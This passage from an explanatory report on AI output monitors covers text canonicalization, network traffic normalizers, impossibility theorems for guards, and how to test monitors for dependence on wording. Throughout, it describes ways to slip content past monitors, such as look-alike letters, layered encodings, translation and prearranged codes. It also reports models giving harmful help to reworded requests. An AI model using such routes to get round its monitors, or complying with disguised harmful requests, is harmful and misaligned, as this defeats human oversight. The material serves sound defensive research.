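| "e" followed by an accent | é | é |
| "ﬁ" as one joined character (a ligature) | unchanged | the letters "f" and "i" |
| "１２ March" with wide digits | unchanged | "12 March" |
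| 2⁵ | unchanged | 25 |
| "Mаrch" with a Cyrillic "а" | unchanged | unchanged |

Unicode's NFC is an ideal canonicalizer for canonical equivalence, since two texts are canonically equivalent exactly when their NFC versions are identical. This is possible because the Unicode Consortium itself defined the equivalence, using a finite table of characters and their replacements. A monitor's policy may define equivalence differently.

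In the fourth row, NFKC merges two different numbers by turning 2⁵, which is 32, into 25. The same conversion could set off the launch-date monitor by turning "1² March", where the small 2 points to a footnote, into "12 March". The Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC blindly because it can remove distinctions that affect meaning.

In the last row, NFKC keeps two words distinct even though they look identical to a reader, because Unicode correctly treats the Cyrillic and Latin letters as different characters. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) explains that Unicode lists easily confused characters separately. A company could use such a list to replace every look-alike with its Latin counterpart. The blocklist would then catch the disguised "March", but the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, would become the English word "cop". This replacement is therefore safest where all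 the messages are in English.

Keeping the original text is one way to limit the damage from merging. Di Cristofaro used NFKC to prepare Instagram posts for language research, and proposed storing the original spelling alongside the converted one. Conversion reduced the number of different characters in a test file from 8,160 to 5,850. It would also have altered 31 emoji, including the trademark sign, which would have become the letters "TM", so Di Cristofaro replaced emoji with their names before converting the rest.

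### Encodings

Software often encodes text so that it can pass through a system that reserves certain characters. In web addresses, a percent sign followed by two digits or letters can stand for a character. "%31" means 1, "%32" means 2, and "%25" means the percent sign itself, so "12" can appear as "%31%32". If a second program then encodes the percent signs, the result is "%2531%2532". Decoding this once gives "%31%32", which a search for "12" would miss. Decoding it again gives "12".

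A canonicalizer should decode repeatedly until nothing changes. This always ends because each replacement shortens the text. Unicode normalization also needs repetition, because one character's replacement can contain another character that has its own replacement. For example, NFKC processes "ẛ", an old-fashioned long "s" with a dot, by first separating the dot and then replacing the long "s" with an ordinary one.

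A canonicalizer with several steps may have to repeat the whole sequence. For example, if it removes an invisible character after the decoding step, a percent sign can end up next to two digits and form a new code that still needs decoding. A simple test is to run the canonicalizer on its own output. If the text changes again, the canonicalizer stopped too early.

Repeated decoding can also make different texts identical. For example, a help page explaining that "%31" stands for the digit 1 would, after decoding, say that "1" stands for the digit 1. The text "%2531" becomes "%31" if the recipient's software decodes it once, and "1" if it decodes it twice. When the number of rounds is unknown, a monitor can check the text after each round and flag it if any version breaks the rule, though this will cause some false alarms.

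Some codes are harder to recognise. Base64 represents data with ordinary letters and digits, so the English words "date" and "page" are valid Base64. Decoding everything that could be Base64 would turn these words into gibberish. The canonicalizer needs some other sign that text is encoded, such as a label in the file.

### Wording

Sentences have no equivalent of the Unicode table. People have agreed on standard forms for narrow kinds of content, such as dates, prices and product codes, but not for everything a sentence can express. The right form would also depend on the policy, as in the launch-date example, and sometimes on what the reader already knows.

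There is a logical obstacle too. Sameness of output carries along a chain: if c(x) = c(y) and c(y) = c(z), then c(x) = c(z). People's judgments that two sentences mean roughly the same do not. Consider these four messages:

- "We launch on 12 March."
- "We launch around 12 March."
- "We launch in mid-March."
- "We launch in March."

Many readers would accept each message as a fair paraphrase of the one before, but the first reveals the day and the last doesn't. A canonicalizer must either merge all four messages or separate two neighbours that many readers consider equivalent. A precise policy settles where to draw the line for one rule, but someone still has to interpret each sentence before converting it.

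A company could ask a language model to rewrite every message in plain, standard English. This would remove some variety, but two equivalent messages might still come out different, and the model might change a fact. Paraphrasing to disrupt hidden messages is easier, because it only has to break the link between the original wording and the code. If the policy concerns a few definite facts, it is better to use a model to find each fact and fixed rules to convert it, as the system for medical notes did.

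### Programs

Programs have exact meanings, so some parts of them do have ideal standard forms. Suppose the company's website shows "Coming soon" unless the product has launched (A) and the visitor has logged in (B). A programmer can write this condition as "not (A and B)" or as "(not A) or (not B)". A truth table lists the result for every combination of inputs:

| A | B | not (A and B) | (not A) or (not B) |
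|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

The last two columns match, so the conditions are equivalent. If the rows always follow the same order, the column of results is an ideal standard form for any condition on A and B.

Each extra input doubles the number of rows in a condition's truth table, so a condition with 30 inputs needs 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 rows. Other methods can take much less computation than writing out the whole table. For example, a program comparing two conditions can search for a single row where they differ, without listing the rest.

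Another approach is to simplify an expression with rewriting rules until no rule applies. *Canonical Reduction Systems in Symbolic Mathematics* sets out two requirements for this to give an ideal standard form. The notes require that the rewriting always ends, and that the result doesn't depend on which rule comes first. Take three rules for a kind of multiplication in which x⁻¹ is the inverse of x:

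1. 1 · x becomes x.
2. x⁻¹ · x becomes 1.
3. (x · y) · z becomes x · (y · z).

Rule 2 turns (x⁻¹ · x) · y into 1 · y, which rule 1 turns into y. But applying rule 3 first gives x⁻¹ · (x · y), and no rule applies to that. The two results are equal but have different forms, so the rules don't always reduce equal expressions to the same form. This can be fixed by adding a rule that turns the second result into the first, then looking for more conflicts. Here the search ends with ten rules, and comparing simplified expressions then confirms every equality that follows from the original three. In other cases each new rule creates more conflicts, and the search may never end.

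For programs in general, no procedure can work every time. An ideal canonicalizer would decide whether any two programs are equivalent, since we could convert both and compare the results. To see why that is impossible, take any program P. Let Q be a program that runs P without showing its output, then prints "done". Let R be a program that prints "done" immediately. Q and R are equivalent exactly when P eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so no program can canonicalize all programs. (Rice's theorem extends the result to other questions about what programs do.)

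Partial standard forms are still common. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, also simplifies the code. It may replace "2 * 3" with "6" or delete a calculation whose result nothing uses. Converting programs that behave differently to the same form would produce broken software, so compiler designers use only rules they believe to be safe. A compiler may turn "not (x < 5)" into "x >= 5" when x is a whole number, but not when x could be the special "not a number" value. As a result, compilers leave many equivalent programs in different forms.

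That caution makes a compiler's simplified code a reasonable input for a code reviewer, who then sees fewer variants of the same flaw. But the reviewer should also have the original code, because simplification removes comments and often names, which can help reveal problems. For example, a function called "check_date" that never checks the date is evidence of a mistake or deliberate deception.

### Where the conversion has to happen

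A good canonicalizer still fails if the recipient and the monitor read different things. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) describes this problem for a monitor that watches the traffic entering an organisation's network. Messages travel in numbered packets, which the receiving computer reassembles. Sometimes two packets have the same position number but carry different data. Some computers keep the first and others the second, so the monitor can't tell which message the recipient will end up with.

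In one example, a four-letter word arrives with two candidates for each letter, so the recipient might see "root", "nice" or any of 14 other combinations. The monitor could consider all 16, but each additional letter with two candidates doubles the number.

Handley and colleagues' solution is a traffic normalizer, a device that all incoming traffic passes through before it reaches the monitor. In the example, it keeps the original version of each letter, so both the monitor and the recipient get "noct". The sender may have intended something else, but the monitor no longer has to predict what the recipient will read. They went through the protocols systematically and found more than 70 such conversions.

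The company could treat the ambiguous date "12/03" the same way. Its software would rewrite the date as "12 March" in the message itself, so customers in Paris and Chicago would read the same date as the monitor. But if the writer meant 3 December, the customer would get the wrong date.

Conversion must come before checking but after any other step that could change the text, including joining pieces. The Unicode Consortium notes that joining two normalized texts can produce one that isn't normalized, for example if the first ends in "a" and the second begins with an accent. A monitor that reads an answer as it is generated must therefore convert across the joins as well as within each piece.

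Conversion should cover everything the monitor reads. A normalizer at the outer edge of a network cleans incoming traffic before the monitor sees it, but outgoing traffic reaches the monitor before the normalizer. Handley and colleagues suggest adding a second normalizer on the other side of the monitor if attacks might come from inside the network. Restarting a normalizer can also leave gaps, because it then has no record of the connections already under way. One earlier design cut those connections off.

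The rule has to go through the same conversion as the messages. If the software changes every message to lower case but the blocklist still contains "12 March" with a capital M, that entry will never match.

It is safer to give the customer the converted text that the monitor checked, because the customer's software may interpret the original differently. Even programs that use the same standard form can disagree. Di Cristofaro found that Sketch Engine, a tool for studying language, applies the standard form NFKC but skips some characters. In a test file, it counted 44 instances of the letter "c", while full conversion gives 45.

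Passing on the converted version causes problems when the conversion changes something the recipient needs. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many further steps it can travel. If the counter is low, a monitor may be unable to determine whether the packet will arrive. A normalizer can raise the counter to ensure that it arrives, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic program that uses low counters to map a route. Handley and colleagues leave such choices to each site because the right balance depends on its users and the threats it faces.

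When a monitor that only watches traffic is overloaded, some of the traffic passes unchecked. A converter that sits in the traffic's path can stop the traffic instead, but then anyone who overloads it could cut off legitimate users.

If the recipient needs the original, the software can check it and then make sure nobody changes it. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) do something similar in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* for AI agents that shop for people. When the agent displays products, it records each product's identifier, price and currency. A purchase goes through only if the signed shopping cart matches that record. The payment token also contains a hash of the cart, a short fingerprint that changes if the cart does, so nobody can use the token for a different cart.

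These comparisons don't depend on how a merchant words a description. In tests, they caught all seven types of altered cart and rejected none of 68 honest ones. But a cart can match the record and still be a bad purchase if a false claim about stock led the agent to choose a more expensive product. Louck and colleagues have the agent ask the user before spending more than necessary. This exposed all 68 such purchases in their test, but it also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product where the user had set no budget.

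### Should training data be converted too?

A blocklist has to go through the same conversion as the messages. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of a classifier's training data, using a detector of AI-written text. Their conversion replaced look-alike letters, removed invisible characters and accents, and standardised punctuation and spacing. They trained one detector on converted text and one on unconverted text, then ran each on both kinds.

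The test came from RAID, a benchmark that includes texts altered in various ways to mislead detectors. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Training text | Text at the time of the check | Recall, unaltered texts | Recall, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted | Unconverted | 95.3% | 79.5% |
| Converted | Converted | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Unconverted | Unconverted | 97.2% | 93.8% |
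| Unconverted | Converted | 97.0% | 96.6% |

Converting texts at the time of the check raised one detector's overall recall by 15.0 percentage points and the other's by 2.8. Each comparison uses the same trained detector, so luck in training can't explain the gains. Nearly all the improvement came from two alterations, look-alike letters and invisible spaces. For the detector trained on unconverted text, recall rose from 86% on look-alike letters and 74% on invisible spaces to 97% on both, the same as on unaltered texts. A working canonicalizer should have this effect, because it gives the detector the same text with or without the alteration.

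Converting the training data had the opposite effect. Many of the altered texts became identical to the originals, and the researchers' software discarded them as duplicates. Of 1,892 sampled texts, only 1,223 distinct ones remained. The detector therefore had no examples of these alterations to learn from. When it later checked unconverted texts, it caught 11% of those with look-alike letters and 1% of those with invisible spaces.

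When the texts were converted at the time of the check, also converting the training data lowered performance by only 2 points. This is weak evidence of harm, because three training runs of one version of the detector, differing only in their random starting point, gave results almost 11 points apart. A version that also used hand-made features of the text lost 7 points, which also suggests harm. Leaving the training data unconverted seems sensible either way, because it gives some protection if the conversion fails or misses a character.

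A blocklist still needs conversion because it matches only exact copies of its entries. A classifier can instead learn from several versions of the same text, including the standard one.

The conversion left the scores unchanged to four decimal places on two other collections of English text, which had no such alterations. Mady and colleagues didn't test other languages, where replacing look-alike letters and removing accents could do more damage.

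The conversion did little or nothing for the other ten categories of text, including paraphrases. Recall on paraphrased texts ranged from 76% to 90% across all versions of the detector, and adding paraphrases to the training data didn't improve the best version. After studying successful entries in a 2024 security contest, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, recommends both normalizing input and isolating a system's instructions from other text. This recommendation fits the view that normalization can deal with formatting but not misleading content.

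## Could any monitor be exact?

Better training removes some of a monitor's mistakes, and standard forms remove others. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask whether enough engineering could remove them all. In their model, a guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output, then blocks the output or passes it. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard can easily be sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything.

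Whether an exact guard can exist depends on whether the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can take any text and correctly answer whether the policy forbids it. The program may take a billion years, but it must always finish.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a model can emit any string of characters, given the right prompt and random choices. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact guard for this model exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

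One direction is immediate. If a program can decide the policy, that program is an exact guard.

For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard. We can then use it to decide whether the policy forbids any given text w:

1. Go through all combinations of prompt and random choices in a fixed order, running the model on each, until it emits w. This search always ends, because the model can emit every string.
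2. Give the guard w together with the prompt that produced it.
3. Read off the verdict, which must be right because the guard is exact and w is a possible output for that prompt.

These steps answer the question for every text, so the policy is decidable. The search would be extremely slow, but decidability only requires that it eventually finish.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard made only finitely many mistakes, someone could add them to it as exceptions and so decide the policy. A sound guard's mistakes are all false alarms, so it must block infinitely many permitted outputs. Even a guard that makes random choices and always reaches a verdict is wrong at least half the time on some output.

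### Which policies are decidable?

Rules about form usually are, and so are some rules about meaning and behaviour.

| What the policy forbids | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text that contains "12 March" | Yes | One pass through the text finds it |
| "March" unless "2019" comes straight after it | Yes | The same pass also checks the next word |
| Text with unbalanced brackets | Yes | A program can count the open brackets |
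| False statements of arithmetic that use only addition | Yes | Mathematicians have had a complete method since 1929 |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a complete method |
| Programs that email the launch date within a million steps on a given input | Yes | A guard can run the program for a million steps |
| Programs that ever email the launch date | No | Rice's theorem |

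The last policy in the table is undecidable for much the same reason that no program can canonicalize all programs. Take any program P, and let Q be a program that runs P without doing anything visible, then emails the launch date to a rival. Q breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so a program that decided the policy would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. Rice's theorem extends this result to any policy that judges programs only by their behaviour, provided that it permits some behaviours and forbids others.

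The same argument works for policies about other behaviour. If the policy permits programs that do nothing, we replace the email with anything it forbids, and if it forbids them, we replace the email with something it permits.

Rice's original theorem is about the results that programs return. Amer and colleagues restate it for the actions that programs perform, because a program can do harm without ever finishing. Their version also shows that a guard can eventually detect a harmful program's harmful action by running the program for long enough, but until such an action occurs, the guard can't determine whether the program is safe or just slow.

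The rule against revealing the launch date in a message isn't in the table because its status depends on how the company defines a leak. Suppose the company defines a leak as any message from which one particular language model, with fixed settings and a time limit, works out the date. That policy is decidable, since the guard can run the model and check its output. The guard would be exact for the written rule, but it would miss messages from which a clever customer could work out the date when the model couldn't.

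### Does it matter what the recipient knows?

Glukhov and colleagues prove a different result, which applies even to outputs of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it. They also assume that the model can apply any reversible encoding the user describes, and that the user may know any decoding, while the guard has no information about which. Under these assumptions, the policy must permit every string or none.

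The proof works by counting. Suppose the policy permits some strings and forbids others, and take an equal number of each. We can pair each of these forbidden strings with a permitted one and define an encoding that swaps the strings in each pair and leaves all others unchanged. If the model emits one of these permitted strings, it could be the encoded form of its forbidden partner, and the recipient might know how to reverse the swap. By the premise, the string is then forbidden, which contradicts the assumption that the policy permits it.

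One string in each group is enough. Suppose the forbidden string is "We launch on 12 March" and the permitted one is "Thank you for your order". To reverse this swap, a customer needs a codebook that already contains the forbidden string. If that is the only entry, the thank-you note can only confirm a date the customer already had in writing. If the codebook has a different polite phrase for every day of the year, the customer can't learn the date from the codebook alone but can learn it from the note.

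So the premise is reasonable for a sender and recipient who have agreed on a code, like the two prisoners, but not for an ordinary customer. No one could know a completely arbitrary decoding, either. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and a codebook with an unrelated entry for each would not fit in any computer. Real recipients know codes with short descriptions. Such codes can still carry a secret, but a guard can reasonably treat some as much more likely than others. Under the theorem, one possible decoding is enough to make a string forbidden, however unlikely that decoding is.

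Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. A model may make mistakes when it applies an encoding, and an attacker usually doesn't know exactly which outputs the provider permits, so the attacker can't design a code around them. They suggest that a provider could restrict the model to a list of approved replies, though this would make the model much less useful. Even then, the choice of reply could carry a coded message, as the prisoners' greetings did.

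The result therefore shows that a guard can't determine with certainty what a text conveys without information about what its reader knows. It doesn't show that guards often fail. It is also compatible with the theorem of Amer and colleagues, because they treat a policy as a fixed set of strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues allow the same string to be forbidden for one reader and permitted for another.

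### Can a fast filter protect a slow model?

An exact guard might exist but take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that are much faster than the model they protect. The designers can query the model while building the filter, but in use the filter has no access to the model's internal workings.

Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter must either let harmful prompts through or block innocent ones. The theorem depends on a cryptographic assumption about time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

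Ball and colleagues argue that the speed limit is realistic, because a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. This is a good reason to expect most filters to use less compute than the model, but it doesn't establish how much less they must use for the theorem to apply. In the formal version, if the model takes about t steps for each token, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε. Ball and colleagues specify only that ε is some number between 0 and 1.

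Suppose ε is 0.5 and the model takes a trillion steps per token. Then t^ε is a million, so the theorem would concern filters that take far fewer than a million steps. A monitor that uses 1% of the model's computation takes ten billion, and the theorem says nothing about it. (This is only an illustration, because the theorem describes what happens as t grows and gives no guarantee at any particular size.)

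The theorem also shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt filter that uses very little compute will work for every possible model, however well the filter is trained, though it could still work well for the developer's own model.

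An activation probe takes little compute, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the probe uses the results of computation the model has already done. This gives developers a reason to prefer low-compute monitors that have access to the model's internals, though it doesn't prove that a probe would succeed where an outside filter fails.

Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters but need other assumptions. If the model cooperates with malicious users, for instance by sharing a secret key with them, filters can fail even when they run for as long as the model does. Another theorem applies to output filters, even those slower than the model. But its proof depends on a specially chosen definition of harm, which no one can consult when the filter runs. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A plain statement of a launch date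 is easy to recognise, but the long-term effects of a complicated business plan may not be.

### Did the events of late 2026 break the assumptions?

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, the number of steps in the new algorithm is mainly determined by the factor

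2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

This doesn't affect the theorems of Ball and colleagues, because none of them assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The main theorem assumes that no shortcut exists for repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a product of two large secret primes. Someone who could find the primes would have a shortcut, so we also need to check whether the new algorithm helps with factoring.

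The new algorithm doesn't speed up factoring. Converting a factoring problem to 3-SAT produces at least as many variables as the original number has binary digits, so the algorithm would take nearly exponential time. The best published factoring methods are already much faster, with an exponent that grows roughly as the cube root of the number of digits. Fortnow similarly points out that the algorithm doesn't help with other hard problems, because converting them to 3-SAT adds too many variables. In practice, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

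News from December 2026 could matter more. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that US agencies had learned from AI companies of discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a valid new discovery but declined to name the algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA relies on the same kind of product of two primes as the puzzles.

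If the discovery turns out to be a fast way to factor such numbers, the main theorem will lose its support. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles from lattice problems, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof would work with those. The theorem about shared secret keys is safer because it needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. One-way functions cannot exist if P equals NP, and whether it does was still open in November, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). Even if all these assumptions failed, that would only remove a proof that fast filters can fail. It would not prove that they work.

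### How much room do the theorems leave?

The theorem of Amer and colleagues is about the number of strings a guard gets wrong, and infinitely many mistakes can still be very rare in practice. For any source of messages and any error rate above zero, some finite list covers all but that share of the messages. A guard could pass the permitted messages on the list and block everything else. This guard would be sound, and if the list covered more than 99% of messages, it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 1% of the time. The list might be too long to write down, and someone would have to label every message on it correctly. But its existence shows that undecidability sets no minimum on a guard's average error.

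A guard with a low average error may still allow large losses when someone is looking for its mistakes. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from an employee who is trying to leak the launch date, half of those attempts succeed, and each leak costs £2 million. The expected loss is at least £100 per message sent, however accurate the guard is on ordinary messages. This calculation also applies to decidable policies if the guard in use is not sound.

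The theorem also doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length, and every model in use has one. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so in principle a table of correct verdicts would be an exact guard. For an undecidable policy, though, no general procedure can produce the right guard for every length limit. If one could, we could decide whether the policy forbids a given text by producing the guard for texts of that length and running it. A particular limit might still have a simple guard that takes little compute, but we can't tell from the theorem.

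Restricting which programs are allowed also helps. If every program must finish within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from the program's text, the guard can run it on a given input and see what it does. A rule about layout alone, such as a required format for comments, doesn't help because it doesn't limit what the programs can do.

A developer can also require each program to come with a proof that it is safe, and have a simple program check the proof. This guard would be sound if the checker is correct and the proof covers the right property. It would reject any safe program that nobody had managed to prove safe. Writing such proofs used to be too much work for most software, but AI models can now find and formalise difficult proofs, so it may become reasonable to require them from an AI agent.

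### Stopping actions instead of predicting them

A monitor can avoid Rice's theorem by watching a program run. Suppose the company lists the actions that its AI agent must never take, such as making the product page public. Before each action, the monitor checks the list and stops the program if the action is on it. The monitor is exact because it stops every program that tries to take a listed action and no others. It can do this because, unlike a code reviewer, it doesn't have to predict what the program will do.

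This requires a precise list and a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one in time. If the agent can also publish the page through a second system that the monitor doesn't watch, the guarantee is lost.

The method fails when the harm lies in the content that an action delivers. A monitor can enforce "Never email anyone outside the company" exactly by checking the address. But to enforce "Never email anyone a program that would delete their files", it has to decide whether to allow the email before anyone runs the attachment. This is the original problem of judging a program from its text, so if the policy on content is undecidable, no monitor can enforce it exactly at the point of sending.

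Sometimes a company can run the check later. If it also controls the recipient's computer, a monitor there can let the program run and stop it when it tries to delete a file. But once a customer has read the launch date in an email, the company has nothing left to intercept, so the monitor has to judge the message before it goes out.

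## How should a monitor be tested for dependence on form?

Nobody can derive a particular monitor's error rate from a theorem, so it has to be measured. Dependence on form is hard to measure because a verdict can change after a rewrite for reasons other than the wording. The rewrite may have changed the meaning, or the monitor may give different verdicts on the same text across runs.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, designed a study that separates these causes. They measured whether language models refuse harmful requests, not whether monitors flag them, and their five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are out of date. But the design carries over to monitors:

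1. Choose a set of harmful items and fix what each one conveys.
2. Write several forms of each item before running any monitor.
3. Check that every form keeps the meaning.
4. Run the monitor repeatedly on one unchanged form to measure its noise.
5. Score every form at the same threshold.
6. Put matched harmless items through the same steps.

A monitor is easier to test in one respect, because a tester can compare its verdict directly with the item's label. Zhou and colleagues needed a judge to decide whether each answer was harmful.

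### Five forms of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. They gave each model every request in the original English, in a paraphrase made by machine translation into another language and back, in Chinese, in English with Chinese noun phrases, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request. The table shows the share of requests that received such help. The averages are calculated from the published rates for each form.

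| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | At least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

The form that drew the most harmful answers varied by model: Chinese for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the paraphrase for GPT-4o, and the original wording for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only six of the 20 comparisons between a rewrite and the original were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and in five of those the rewrite drew fewer harmful answers. But between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe answer in at least one other form.

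### What an average hides

An adversary can choose the form of a request, so the last column, the union over forms, counts a request if any form of it works. For Gemini 2.5 Pro this is 27.8%. Judged only by averages, rewording would seem to make the model safer, since its rate falls from 14.9% to 10.2%.

The share of requests that a monitor misses in at least one form can be much larger than its average miss rate, because it can miss different requests in different forms. Suppose the launch-date monitor misses two of ten leaks in English and two of the same ten in French, for an average miss rate of 20%. An employee who can choose the language can get two leaks through if the monitor misses the same two in both languages, and four if it misses a different two in each.

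For a monitor, the union is the share of harmful items that it misses in at least one form. The union includes items that the monitor misses in every form, which the label flip rate leaves out.

Adding a form can never shrink the union. If failures in different forms had been independent, the five forms would have produced unions of 26% to 58%. The actual unions were smaller because a request that failed in one form was more likely to fail in another. On average, one form revealed 53% of the union, three revealed 85%, and four revealed 93%.

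Five forms reveal 100% by definition, because the union contains only requests that failed in at least one of those five. Leaving out one form at random lost 7% of the union. A request that failed in exactly one form would be lost one time in five, so such requests make up about a third of the union. A sixth form would therefore probably have added more. Three of the four rewrites also relied on the same machine-translation tools, so a more varied set might have overlapped less. For these reasons, Zhou and colleagues present the 85% as a description of these five forms, not as an estimate of how much three forms reveal in general.

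The union also accumulates labelling errors. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times, and a scorer that checked only for refusal phrases marked at least one answer to every request as a success. Some of the answers were incoherent. The equivalent error in a monitor test is counting a miss when the monitor correctly lets through a rewrite that has lost its harmful meaning.

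### Writing and checking the forms

Writing the forms in advance gives every monitor the same texts. If testers keep rewriting until one monitor fails, the set will be unfairly hard for that monitor. Zhou and colleagues also wrote the forms in advance because some earlier studies asked the model under test to translate a request before answering it, so the results depended on its translation skill as well as its safety. Models may also refuse to rewrite harmful text, or may soften it, so Zhou and colleagues used machine translation for most of the forms.

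Claude then checked whether each rewrite kept the intent. It approved 92% to 94% of the rewrites in three of the forms, but only 82% of the indirect questions. Counting only approved rewrites reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's union from 27.8% to 25.9%, so changes of meaning explain little of the result. The check would have been stronger with a different judge, since Claude also scored the answers.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* describes a stricter check, which required rewrites to keep file names, dates and amounts unchanged and to add no urgency or permission. Two models from different companies judged every rewrite, and people read all 580 in the first batch and repaired one. The researchers finalized the texts before testing any guard on them. Such care is worthwhile even for mechanical rewrites, because Hort and colleagues found errors in more than half of the code transformations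 they checked.

### Is it the wording or just noise?

To measure noise, Zhou and colleagues ran the original requests five times on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. DeepSeek-V3 still phrased 98% of its repeat answers differently. But none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe on either model, whereas 9.2% and 6.2% did when the form changed. Zero out of 370 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, so noise can't explain the difference for these two models. The largest effect was on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but nobody measured its noise.

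The number of repeats should match the number of forms, because noise produces a union too, and that union grows with every run.

Some monitors are much noisier than those two models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, a placebo that altered only the spacing of the user's request changed none of Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts but 12.7% of gpt-oss-120b's. English rewordings changed 12.4% to 14.9% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, so nearly all of those changes were probably noise.

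Individual verdicts can be noisy even when the overall score is stable. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a language-model judge with nothing changed and found that 21.2% of its outcomes on individual prompts changed, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. That judge compared pairs of answers, so the rate at which a monitor's verdicts change could be quite different.

Testers should measure noise at the same settings the monitor will run with in use. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Testers should also run the repeats at about the same time as the rewrites. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* added more repeats, it collected new control runs alongside them, in case a provider had updated its model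 since the first tests.

### One threshold, and harmless items too

A monitor in use normally applies one threshold to every message, whatever its form, so a tester should set the threshold once, on ordinary harmless messages, and keep it fixed, as Karne did. A ranking score such as AUROC, the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, can understate the effect of form. Qwen3Guard's AUROC fell only from 1.00 to 0.85 between the blunt and indirect versions of Karne's requests, but the share of requests it flagged fell by more than half.

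Recall alone can also mislead, because a monitor that flagged every message in Chinese would catch every harmful request in Chinese. Each harmful item therefore needs a harmless partner that goes through the same rewrites. The partner for "We launch on 12 March" might be "We close for stocktaking on 12 March".

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the monitor Latent Guard on familiar kinds of prompt and on prompts in which the same elaborate framing surrounded both harmful and harmless requests. On the familiar prompts, it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly. On the framed prompts, the share of harmful prompts it passed plus the share of harmless prompts it flagged came to between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model it was reading. A perfect monitor would score 0, and random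 guessing would score 1.

A test should report the false positive rate separately for each form. In the same study, one probe's threshold was suitable for harmless prompts with alarming words, but at that threshold the probe flagged 59% of the harmless prompts in elaborate framing.

Zhou and colleagues also tested harmless prompts. For 6% to 18% of these, models answered the original but refused the reworded version. This suggests rewording causes errors in both directions. But the harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

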